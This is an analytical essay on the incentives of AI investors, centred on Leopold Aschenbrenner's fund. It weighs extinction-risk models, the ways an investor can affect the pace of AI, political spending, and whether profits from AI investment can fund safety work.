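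The result depends on how much profit she gives up by going slowly. If slow development eventually multiplied her wealth by 2.9, it would be the better choice even in purely financial terms, since 0.99 × 2.9 is 2.87. An investor who believes caution only postpones her profit has little reason to resist it, unless waiting is expensive.

### Investors also want to live

The obvious reply is that the investor would die too. Any sane person would consider her own death worse than losing her portfolio, so her wish to survive should make her careful.

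A model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones shows when this reply works. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use AI to raise consumption by 10% a year but faces a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. (He says openly that he made up the risk figures.) Going on for another year is worthwhile as long as

v(c) < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and economists' estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, so v is now about 6. The ratio g/δ is 10, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable in comparison. When v reaches 10, they should stop.

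How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ drops to 5 and society should not start at all.

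The big difference between 1 and 2 is because, at 2, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and the ceiling is 7, the average American is already at 6, so unlimited wealth could add only one point. Someone who consumes ten times the average is at 6.9 and has almost nothing left to gain. Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with extinction.

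We can also put the made-up figures from the previous calculation into his formula if we assume that consumption rises in step with wealth. The average American should then choose fast development at a risk aversion of 1, narrowly choose it at 2 (6.33 against 6.27 on the scale above), and choose slow development at 3. An investor who consumes ten times the average should already choose slow development at a risk aversion of 2. She would accept a risk of at most about 1.5% under fast development, compared with about 50% if she considered only her expected wealth.

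So the reply is strong, especially when applied to the very rich. A billionaire who thinks fast AI development has a 5% chance of killing him, and who values money for what it lets him consume, should want to slow it down.

Jones found an important exception. AI might also cure diseases, and extra years of life do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. In a second version of the model, AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking:

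| Risk aversion | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes unlimited at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but doubling life expectancy to 200 years justifies a risk of more than one in four. An investor who expects AI to extend her own life could therefore favour speed for reasons unrelated to her shares. Judging her motives requires knowing what she expects AI to do for her health as well as what she owns.

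The reply has other weak points. It assumes that rich people want money mainly to consume. Someone who wants it for influence, for philanthropy or to beat other investors may value the second billion nearly as much as the first. Jones's model also assumes that everyone shares equally in the gains. Someone whose income would stay the same should prefer slow development at any level of risk aversion, because fast development would raise her risk of dying without making her richer. Even an investor whose fear of death makes her somewhat cautious may therefore accept more risk than the public would. And her wish to survive affects the pace of AI only if she thinks her own choices can change it. Otherwise, she can hope for a slowdown and still keep her shares.

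In 2020, four years before he started the fund, Aschenbrenner wrote a paper that extends an earlier model by Jones, and Jones cites it. In the paper, he suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on reducing them. That makes it hard to argue that he never considered the trade-off, though we can't infer from it how risk-averse he is.

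### Fees, borrowing and short horizons

A fund manager's incentives differ from those of someone who invests only her own money. The next table applies the same invented odds to a fund with $100 of capital, whose manager keeps 20% of the profits. It leaves out interest on the loan, and the investors' figures are before fees.

| | If fast development goes well | If slow development goes well | Expected value, fast | Expected value, slow | Fast ÷ slow |
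|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, no borrowing | $300 | $150 | $285 | $148.50 | 1.9 |
| Investors, $100 borrowed | $500 | $200 | $475 | $198 | 2.4 |
| Manager's fee, no borrowing | $40 | $10 | $38 | $9.90 | 3.8 |
| Manager's fee, $100 borrowed | $80 | $20 | $76 | $19.80 | 3.8 |

Faster AI nearly doubles the investors' expected wealth but nearly quadruples the manager's expected fee, because the fee depends only on profits. Borrowing doesn't change the ratio for the manager, but it doubles the amount he stands to gain.

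A manager who shares in profits also doesn't have to pay anything back after a loss. Suppose he can earn a safe 10% on the $100, or take a bet with equal chances of gaining 60% and losing 40%. Both options return 10% on average, but the safe one earns him a $2 fee, while the bet earns him $12 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $6 on average. Many funds reduce this incentive to take the bet with a rule that the manager earns no further profit share until the fund has made up its losses. But after a very large loss under this rule, he can be tempted to take bigger risks or to close the fund and start another.

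It helps if the manager has his own money at stake. If $4 of the $100 is his, the bet costs him $1.60 when it goes wrong. He still does better on average with the bet, at about $6.20 against $2.30 without it, but if that $4 is nearly all he has, the prospect of losing 40% of it may well stop him. This is the best reason to take seriously Aschenbrenner's statement that almost all his wealth is in his fund, though the July collapse shows that such a commitment does not guarantee caution.

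Leverage can also make a temporary loss permanent. The fall in chip shares on 14 September lasted a few days, and an investor without debts could have ignored it. A fund with chip shares worth three times its capital would have lost almost 18% of that capital in one day, and more than a third on 5 November. Its lenders might have made it sell before prices recovered. Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner’s $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) makes the same point about July, when three of the large holdings in Aschenbrenner's fund, Sandisk, Nebius and SharonAI, each lost at least 30%. With threefold leverage, a 30% fall takes 90% of the capital. So a heavily indebted investor has a reason to oppose even a short, harmless pause.

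A short horizon has a similar effect. If a manager collects his fees within three years and the catastrophe would come after ten, the risk no longer reduces his expected fee, so the $38 in the table becomes $40. But delay hurts him considerably. An investment that triples in five years returns about 25% a year, and if a pause stretches this to seven years, the return falls to about 17%. A patient owner still triples her money, but the manager has to explain two poor years to clients who may withdraw theirs.

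Aschenbrenner's incentives have therefore changed since July. The fund has repaid its loans, so it can now wait out a slowdown that would have ruined it in the summer. If he returns to leveraged trading, as Hedgeweek reports he plans to, he will again have much more to lose from a short delay.

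## Tracing whether the investor can change the pace of AI

A pensioner whose index fund holds Nvidia shares also gains from faster AI progress, but nobody worries about her incentives because she can't speed it up. An investor with more money or a larger audience can affect the pace of AI in four ways: by supplying capital, voting as a shareholder, persuading people in government and funding election campaigns.

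### Buying shares from other investors

When a fund buys Micron shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not to Micron. This is called a secondary purchase. In a primary purchase, the company issues new shares and receives the money, which it can spend on chips, buildings or researchers.

A secondary purchase can still help the company a little. Extra demand raises the share price, so the company gets more for any new shares it sells later. This means a lower cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for funding the company. If that return drops from 10% to 9%, a data centre that would earn 9.5% becomes worth building.

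The best-known estimate of this effect comes from research on ethical investors, who do the opposite by selling shares in companies they disapprove of. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) explain in a slide deck that each seller has to find a buyer, the buyer wants a lower price, and the lower price raises the company's cost of capital. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) say the size of the effect depends on how much of investors' money is ethical, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market.

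A textbook version of the calculation looks like this:

change in cost of capital ≈ p × d × e × (1 − r²)

Here p is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, d is the avoided companies' fraction of the market, e is the fraction of all money in the market that belongs to ethical investors, and r is the correlation between the avoided shares and the others. If r were 1, the two groups of shares would be perfect substitutes, so other investors would buy the unwanted shares without a discount and the effect would be zero.

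In the United States, ethical investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, and the correlation is very high. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), the two economists calculate from these inputs that the cost of capital rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. (The textbook formula gives 0.41, assuming p is 6% and r is 0.93.) On a data centre that costs $1 billion, the increase comes to $44,000 a year. An earlier version of their estimate was 0.35 basis points, which rose to 8 with a trade group's much higher count of ethical money, as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* reports.

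The same formula works in reverse for someone who buys AI shares. In it, d × e is the value of the shares that change hands as a fraction of the whole market, which is 0.5% for ethical investors. Aschenbrenner's fund disclosed $5.5 billion of holdings at the end of 2025, or about 0.008% of a US stock market worth roughly $70 trillion. Holdings of that size would lower the cost of capital for AI companies by less than 0.01 basis points. Even with the $20.2 billion that the fund disclosed for June 2026 and a correlation of only 0.7, the reduction would be under 0.1 basis points, which would save less than $10,000 a year on the same data centre.

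Some researchers think investors' tastes have a much larger effect. *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2022) cites a 2019 study of companies with poor scores on environmental, social and governance criteria. Companies that scored one standard deviation lower had expected returns 0.13 percentage points higher per month, or about 1.6 points a year. On a $1 billion project, that is nearly $16 million a year, enough to change a decision. But companies with low scores may be riskier, for example more likely to be sued, and investors would then demand higher returns even if nobody avoided them on principle. Berk and van Binsbergen found no detectable difference in the cost of capital between targeted companies and others, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Engagement better than divestment for dirty companies*.

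The larger figure would also measure the combined effect of very many investors. If it holds for AI, the general enthusiasm of the past few years has probably made data centres noticeably cheaper to finance, but one fund's purchases account for a tiny part of that effect.

The formula may understate Aschenbrenner's influence in two ways. First, he bought large parts of small companies, where one buyer matters more than in the market as a whole. CoreWeave's share price jumped after his forced sales ended, which suggests that his trading could move a price, though only for a short time. Second, other investors may copy him. The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* reports that people searched his quarterly filings for clues about the next big AI trade. If they copy him, the money that follows a purchase could exceed the purchase itself. Either effect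 could speed up AI only if the company sold new shares while the price was still high.

This channel is limited compared with actual spending on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. The fund's $5.5 billion is less than 1% of that, and even this overstates its contribution. The figure included options at notional value, and most of the rest bought shares from other investors, so little or none of it paid for buildings or chips.

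The July sale to Citadel happened to test the same point. Most of the fund's listed shares changed owners within days, and the build-out continued.

### Which private deals bought new shares

Private deals are different, because a young company usually sells new shares when it raises money. The table lists the fund's known private deals. It also includes SharonAI, which is listed, because listed companies can sell new shares directly to investors too. The details come from Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026); an Anthropic announcement republished by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund; Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness surpasses $20 billion* (2026); the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia; and SharonAI's results (Sharon AI, 2026).

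| Company | What it does | The deal | New shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatX | Designs AI chips | Led a round of over $500m with the trading firm Jane Street, February 2026 | Yes |
| Physical Intelligence | Makes AI models that control robots | Led a round of about $1bn with Lux Capital, 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Makes Claude | One of many investors in a later funding round | Yes |
| Anthropic | Makes Claude | First purchase, 2025 | Not established |
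| Source Foundry | Develops chip-making equipment | $100m, then $400m in August 2026 | Probably |
| Fluidstack | Rents out computing power | Holds a stake of unknown size | Not established |
| SharonAI | Rents out computing power | Held shares and warrants in June 2026 | Partly, if it used the warrants |

The value of a stake is a poor measure of how much money the company received. Anthropic made up about 20% of the fund's assets by mid-2026, but its valuation had risen greatly since the fund's first purchase. If the fund paid $1 billion for shares that are now worth $5 billion, Anthropic got at most $1 billion. Anthropic would get nothing if the fund sold those shares to another investor. In July, the fund discussed selling its Anthropic stake to Sequoia and Greenoaks for $3.5 billion, which would have gone to the fund's lenders.

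SharonAI shows what new money can do. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.9 million, too little to buy many chips. But it raised $1.6 billion by selling securities privately and $350 million through convertible notes, and ended June with $1.9 billion in cash. By August it had secured 212 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The company's results do not name the buyers, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, came from Aschenbrenner.

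The August 2026 investment went to Source Foundry. Before the recipient was known, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund had invested $400 million barely a week after nearly collapsing. According to *Situational Awareness invested $500 million in chip startup Source Foundry* (2026), the Wall Street Journal then named the company, and Bloomberg's sources put the fund's total investment at $500 million.

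The reports don't specify whether the $400 million bought new shares, but it probably bought mostly or entirely new ones, because Source Foundry was only a year old and had few early shareholders who could have sold that much. Inc. Russia reports a valuation of $5 billion, which would make $400 million about 8% of the company. It also reports that Source Foundry has raised several hundred million dollars in total. If that total is right, Aschenbrenner's fund supplied most of it.

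Source Foundry wants to compete with the Dutch company ASML, the only company that sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. One of these machines can cost more than $400 million. If Source Foundry succeeded, chip makers would no longer depend on a single supplier, and AI companies might get more chips sooner.

Whether any of these deals changed the pace of AI depends on what would have happened without the fund. Anthropic's round included Blackstone, Fidelity and many other large investors, and someone else would almost certainly have taken the fund's place. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, says much the same about his own money. MatX also had other willing backers, including the chip company Marvell and the Collison brothers. Source Foundry is the best candidate for a company that would have grown more slowly without the fund, but it was also backed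 by Sequoia and might have raised the money elsewhere.

But Source Foundry had no product or revenue when the fund invested, and new chip-making equipment takes years to develop. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could, the company's machines will come too late to affect the timing. The investment could speed up AI only if AGI takes longer than he expects, or if the machines add computing power after AGI arrives.

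### Votes at Core Scientific

Shares also carry votes, and Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would achieve more by buying shares and voting than by selling. An investor who wanted faster AI could also buy shares and vote for it.

The obvious place to look is the fund's stake in Core Scientific, a data-centre company. In July 2025, CoreWeave offered to buy the company with its own shares. While that bid was open, the fund's stake rose from 5.8% in August to 9.4% in the autumn. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer on 30 October, after another hedge fund, Two Seas Capital, had campaigned against it as too low.

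Aschenbrenner's fund is not known to have announced how it voted. US rules require investment managers like his to publish their votes on executive pay, but not on mergers. The fund's motives are hard to infer. It had called the shares undervalued, which is a reason to reject a cheap offer, but it also invested in CoreWeave at various times, and a CoreWeave shareholder would want a low price.

A merger like this one needs the approval of more than half of all shares, so a holder of 9.4% who votes against it supplies nearly a fifth of the votes needed to block it. That is a lot for one investor but not enough to decide the outcome alone. The fund's share of the vote may have been smaller than 9.4%, because shareholders can only vote shares they held on a fixed date before the meeting.

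Even a decisive vote would have had little effect on AI. The dispute was about the takeover price, and CoreWeave was already renting space in Core Scientific's data centres. The takeover would have changed who owned the buildings, and perhaps how cheaply CoreWeave could borrow to expand them, but the same computers would have kept running in them.

The fund's other stakes give it little control today. Its holding in Core Scientific has fallen below 5%. Its Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $5 billion, are about 0.4% of the company at the $1.4 trillion valuation that Hedgeweek reported Anthropic was aiming for before its listing. Most of its 19.9% stake in SharonAI consisted of warrants, which usually carry no votes until the holder turns them into shares.

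### The essay's reception in Washington

Aschenbrenner's ideas have probably reached further than his money. According to Goldman (2025), policymakers and national security officials passed his essay around, Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, and he later spoke privately with politicians and the heads of technology companies. Goldman compares Aschenbrenner's ambition to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1946 "Long Telegram" warned Washington about the Soviet Union.

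Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, first thought "Oh man, another one." After reading the essay, he expected "some general or national security person" to conclude that it required action. He also worried that others would use it to justify going faster, whatever Aschenbrenner intended.

It is much harder to find a decision that the essay changed. In November 2024, five months after it came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison, but the commission could have got the idea elsewhere. Washington was already treating AI as a contest with China in October 2022, when it introduced the first broad restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. An AI governance expert told Goldman that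 Aschenbrenner had written up what was already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies. If so, he may have brought those views to Washington sooner, but officials would probably have heard them anyway.

Some AI safety researchers consider the essay harmful. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapprove of him "stoking the U.S.-China race". Critics worry that American officials who believe AGI will decide the balance of power will push for speed, Chinese officials will see this and do the same, and neither country will then feel able to stop for safety tests.

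The defence, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the essay, is that a secure lead gives a country time to work on safety. A country that is two years ahead can spend one of them making its systems safe and still be first, which a two-month lead would not allow. In this view, China will race whatever Americans publish, so the main concern is whether the United States has time to spare.

An example with made-up numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that under current policy the United States would build AGI in 36 months and China in 48.

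| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| The US speeds up, China doesn't react | 30 months | 48 months | 18 months |
| The US speeds up, China reacts | 30 months | 40 months | 10 months |
| The US only stops theft of its research | 36 months | 54 months | 18 months |

The defence works in the second row, where American researchers get 18 months with an AGI system before China has one. They may learn more about its dangers in that time than from years of work on weaker systems. In the third row, the United States has a smaller lead than it started with, and both countries get AGI earlier. The result depends on how strongly China reacts, which nobody has measured.

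The last row shows why a reader can accept Aschenbrenner's advice on security and reject the other half. Better security slows China down without speeding anyone up, a distinction Messinger also drew.

The defence also assumes that the leader will use its lead to slow down, which is doubtful if several American companies are competing. If the second-best company is two months behind the best, the best cannot safely wait a year, no matter how far behind China is. Aschenbrenner proposes a government project that would end this competition. So the defence is weak unless officials also adopt that part of his plan, and as of November 2026 the leading AI companies still compete with one another.

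Aaronson's worry is serious for the same reason. Officials can take the call for speed and ignore the conditions meant to make it safe. Aschenbrenner's fund would profit if they did, because it invests in data centres and power stations and would earn little from better security at OpenAI. His financial interest therefore gives him no reason to object when readers use the essay selectively, though this doesn't prove that he wrote it to make money.

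His views on China may well be right, and he might have published them even if he had no fund. The charge about the AI race is plausible but unproven, and the essay's critics have a better case against its call for speed than against its call for security.

### Money for election campaigns

Four large technology companies planned to spend more than ten thousand times as much on capital projects in 2026 as the main pro-industry campaign group spent on that year's elections. But a law can bind all four companies, so a small sum spent on politics could in principle affect the pace of AI more than a large sum spent on shares.

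That group is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, although its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. The network's non-profit arm can run political issue ads without disclosing its donors.

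Investors supplied much of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is among the largest investors in AI, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway also contributed. Neither Aschenbrenner nor his fund appears as a donor in any of the reports. Andreessen and Horowitz spent $116 million across all causes over the election cycle, and the Brockmans spent $50 million, mostly on Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

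Leading the Future wants one national set of AI rules instead of different rules in each state. Its strategist Zac Moffatt described the candidates it supports as "pro-innovation" in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The donations could speed up AI most directly by helping to get Congress to pass light national rules that override stricter state laws. AI companies would then have fewer legal reasons to delay a model or a data centre.

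Public First, on the other side, supports stricter oversight. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to its Public First Action arm in February 2026 and later gave more. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The gift isn't necessarily a sacrifice because, as Luria said, Anthropic may gain from some of the rules.

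The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays WIRED's reporting. The most expensive losing candidate was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, citing TechCrunch, reports that two linked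 committees spent $4.8 million on her campaign, while NDTV Profit puts the figure at more than $4.1 million.

The network's best-known success is the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. But Public First spent almost twice as much to support him as Leading the Future spent to stop him, so money does not seem to have decided the race. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help.

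The two networks spent most of this money early. They put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS relays. They may have chosen primaries because fewer people vote in them, so each advertisement has more influence. The Intercept says the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Both explanations could be true. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and in September Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million.

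Election results may also be the wrong measure of the network's influence, because they don't show whether its spending changed what lawmakers do in office. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, argues that the network wanted to frighten lawmakers away from regulating AI at all. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop a bill without anyone outside her office knowing. Donations to candidates who were going to win anyway may also make them more willing to listen to the donors.

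So far, political donations haven't produced the results that AI investors wanted. Democrats took control of Congress, and several promised to act against AI companies. The donors' influence on AI law will be easier to judge once the new Congress votes on whether federal rules should override state rules.

### Ranking the channels

The channels below are listed by how good the evidence is that each one lets an investor change the pace of AI, not by how large its effect could be.

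1. **New capital.** Companies that make models, chips and robots received the money, and it is clear what they can use it for. The weak point is whether they would have raised it from someone else. Venture capital firms have more of this kind of influence than most hedge funds, because they mainly buy new shares.
2. **Political money.** The donors, amounts and targets are mostly public, and both networks openly want to change the law. There is little evidence yet that they have succeeded.
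3. **Ideas.** Many people confirm that officials read Aschenbrenner's essay, but no one has traced a particular decision to it. The effect could still be larger than that of all the fund's investments, and for most think tanks it is the only channel that matters.
4. **Votes.** There is one documented case, in which the fund's vote is unknown and the outcome made little difference to AI.
5. **Trading in existing shares.** Here the evidence is fairly good that the effect of a single fund is close to zero.

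Situational Awareness's large listed portfolio, which attracted most of the attention, was therefore the least important source of its power over AI. Its private investments and its founder's access to officials deserve closer scrutiny, and both survived the collapse in July.

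## Testing the claim that profits will pay for safety

Some investors who fear AI buy shares in it anyway and say they will spend the profits on making it safer. Their best argument is that, because most purchases have little effect on the pace of AI, a worried investor who stays out leaves the shares and the profit to someone less worried. By one rough estimate, philanthropists will give AI safety non-profits about $1.6 billion in 2026, so a donor with a few billion could change what the whole field can afford. Her shares would also be worth most if AI advanced quickly, which is when safety work would be most urgent.

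### Earning to give and mission hedging

Earning to give means making money in order to donate it. An engineer who could become a safety researcher might work in finance instead and pay the salaries of three researchers. Whether this does more good depends on how much she really donates, what the recipients achieve with it and how much harm her job does. The idea's most famous follower was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised large grants to effective altruist charities. After FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost grants they had counted on and faced demands to return others, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

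Mission hedging is about when the money arrives. It means investing in what does well when the problem one cares about gets worse. The economist Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, built the first model of it. A foundation chooses its investments, an unpredictable event changes both their value and the size of the problem, and the foundation then spends everything it has on reducing the problem. If it moves a dollar from asset k to asset j, the expected benefit changes by

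E[U] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + Cov(U, rⱼ − rₖ)

where U is the good that one more dollar does, rⱼ and rₖ are the returns on the two assets, E means the average over all possible outcomes, and Cov (covariance) measures whether two things tend to rise together. The first part is the ordinary reason to prefer the asset with the higher return. The second part is positive if asset j pays well when money is most useful. A charity that fights lung cancer might therefore buy tobacco shares, because they gain value when more people smoke.

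The hedge works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is bigger. Roth Tran gives two situations where this happens. In one, each new bit of harm is worse than the last, as when a species loses the final piece of its habitat. In the other, spending removes a fixed fraction of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in fifty to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

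AI may not resemble either case. Fast progress makes safety work more urgent, but it also leaves less time to turn money into research. A grant that trains a researcher over five years achieves little if AGI arrives in two. Roth Tran makes modest claims for the strategy, calling it "a specific strategy for specific foundations" in the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) and saying that she isn't arguing against divestment in general.

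### A donor with $100 million

Suppose a donor has $100 million to spend on AI safety. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If she buys an AI fund, her money triples if AI is fast and halves if it is slow. If she holds cash, she has $100 million either way. Let p be the probability that AI is fast, and let v be how much safety a dollar buys in the fast world compared with the slow one. The two choices are then worth, in millions of slow-world dollars:

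- AI fund: p × 300 × v + (1 − p) × 50
- Cash: p × 100 × v + (1 − p) × 100

The fund buys more safety whenever v is greater than (1 − p) ÷ 4p.

| Probability that AI is fast | Average value of the AI fund | The fund buys more safety if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62.5m | 4.75 |
| 10% | $75m | 2.25 |
| 20% | $100m | 1 |
| 50% | $175m | 0.25 |

At 50%, the fund does better than cash even if a dollar buys much less in the fast world, but only because its average return is so high. That supports earning to give, whether or not the fund works as a hedge. At 20%, the fund and the cash have the same average value, so the fund can do better only by paying more when a dollar buys more safety. If v is 3, the fund buys $220 million worth of safety and the cash buys $140 million. Roth Tran's formula gives the same $80 million difference, all of it from the covariance.

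This assumes that the 300th million does as much good as the first. If four times the money buys only twice the safety, v has to be above 1.6, rather than 1, in the 20% case.

Other donors matter even more. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates that the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If much of that goes to AI safety, the field will already have far more money when AI does well. Suppose all the other donors hold the same AI fund as ours and, as before, quadrupling their combined money doubles the safety it buys. For a donor who is small compared with the rest, an original v of 3 shrinks to about 1.2, and the fund buys only 9% more safety than cash, down from 57%. With an original v of 2, cash would be the better choice.

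There is some evidence that the field can absorb more money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, tripled its technical safety staff in about a year and raised its grants in that area from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. One of its grantmakers thinks each dollar achieved about as much as before. But perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate such grants seriously, and they could not quickly spend a hundred times as much.

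The money also has to be available in time. With p at 20% and v at 3, the fund beats cash only if the donor can spend at least 56% of her $300 million before it is too late. Shares she cannot sell are no use to her, and neither is a fund that collapses while AI keeps advancing. Anyone who held Aschenbrenner's fund as a hedge against fast AI lost most of that money in July 2026, even though AI had not slowed down.

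### If the investment speeds up AI

Now suppose the investment raises the probability of fast AI by a small amount, q. Let H be the harm of getting the fast world instead of the slow one, measured as the safety spending that would make up for it. The investment's expected harm is then q × H. The donor gained $80 million by choosing the fund, so she does more harm than good if q is greater than $80 million ÷ H.

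| Harm of fast AI, in safety spending | Largest acceptable increase in its probability |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.08 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.008 percentage points |

A donor who thinks fast AI could kill everyone should use a very large H. Her fear makes the hedge attractive, but it also means she can accept only a tiny speed-up.

Buying shares on the stock exchange has almost no effect on AI progress, so the hedge probably still works. Roth Tran relies on similar evidence, citing a model by Heinkel and colleagues in which environmentally minded investors need to make up at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before their withdrawal makes it clean up. To reduce the risk further, she suggests that foundations keep their combined holdings small compared with the company's market value, or buy something that rises with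 the company's shares but doesn't finance it. An anti-tobacco foundation, for instance, could invest in a maker of tobacco-related medical devices.

A start-up's first funding round offers no such protection, because the company receives the money and may have few other backers.

### Jaan Tallinn's policy and Wei Dai's refusal

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for AI safety work for years and was one of Anthropic's first investors. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. In an online discussion, he defended it with three reasons:

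1. Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start.
2. The amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth.
3. The world needs his giving more if AI progresses faster.

He is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money without him. But he also believes its founders did not want venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, investors like him offered something most others could not. He allows that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit staff, so his endorsement could have mattered even if his money was easy to replace.

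Any investor can also give the first reason. If twenty investors each correctly believe that the other nineteen would fill the gap, none of them feels responsible for the company they all fund. Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair if one judges a policy that many similar people follow, and not just his own act. He says he is open to improving the policy, and that it is often unclear whether a given effort helps or harms. But a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't look obviously better to him.

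His past giving supports the second reason, and it is better evidence than a promise about future profits. Grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives much of his money, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. The fund's list omits about half of his giving.

Tallinn admits a weakness in the third reason. Shares in private companies are hard to sell, which already limits his giving. He says his policy doesn't work very well if AGI is very close, because he may not get the money out in time. Yet that is when he thinks his giving is most needed. A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, but early shareholders usually have to wait several months after the listing.

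Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and views on safety, and to avoid taking part in activities he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Roth Tran answers the first worry by saying that a foundation can explain that its investment is strategic. This is easier for an anti-smoking foundation, because nobody will mistake it for a friend of the tobacco industry. A safety donor who joins an AI start-up's first funding round, however, looks like a supporter whatever he says. Tallinn also took the problem seriously and discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about AI, around the time he invested.

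Dai's objection to taking part is partly moral, and showing that other investors would supply the money anyway doesn't answer that part. For readers who care only about consequences, the moral part adds nothing to the q × H above.

For anyone deciding whom to trust, bias is the most important of his reasons because it affects the promise. The donor decides what counts as safety, and she owns shares that some safety work would hurt. In the example with p at 20% and v at 3, the AI fund loses its advantage if bias leads her to waste 36% of the money. Roth Tran mentions a related danger in a footnote: if a foundation pays its staff from an endowment that depends on one company's shares, the staff may fight that company less hard.

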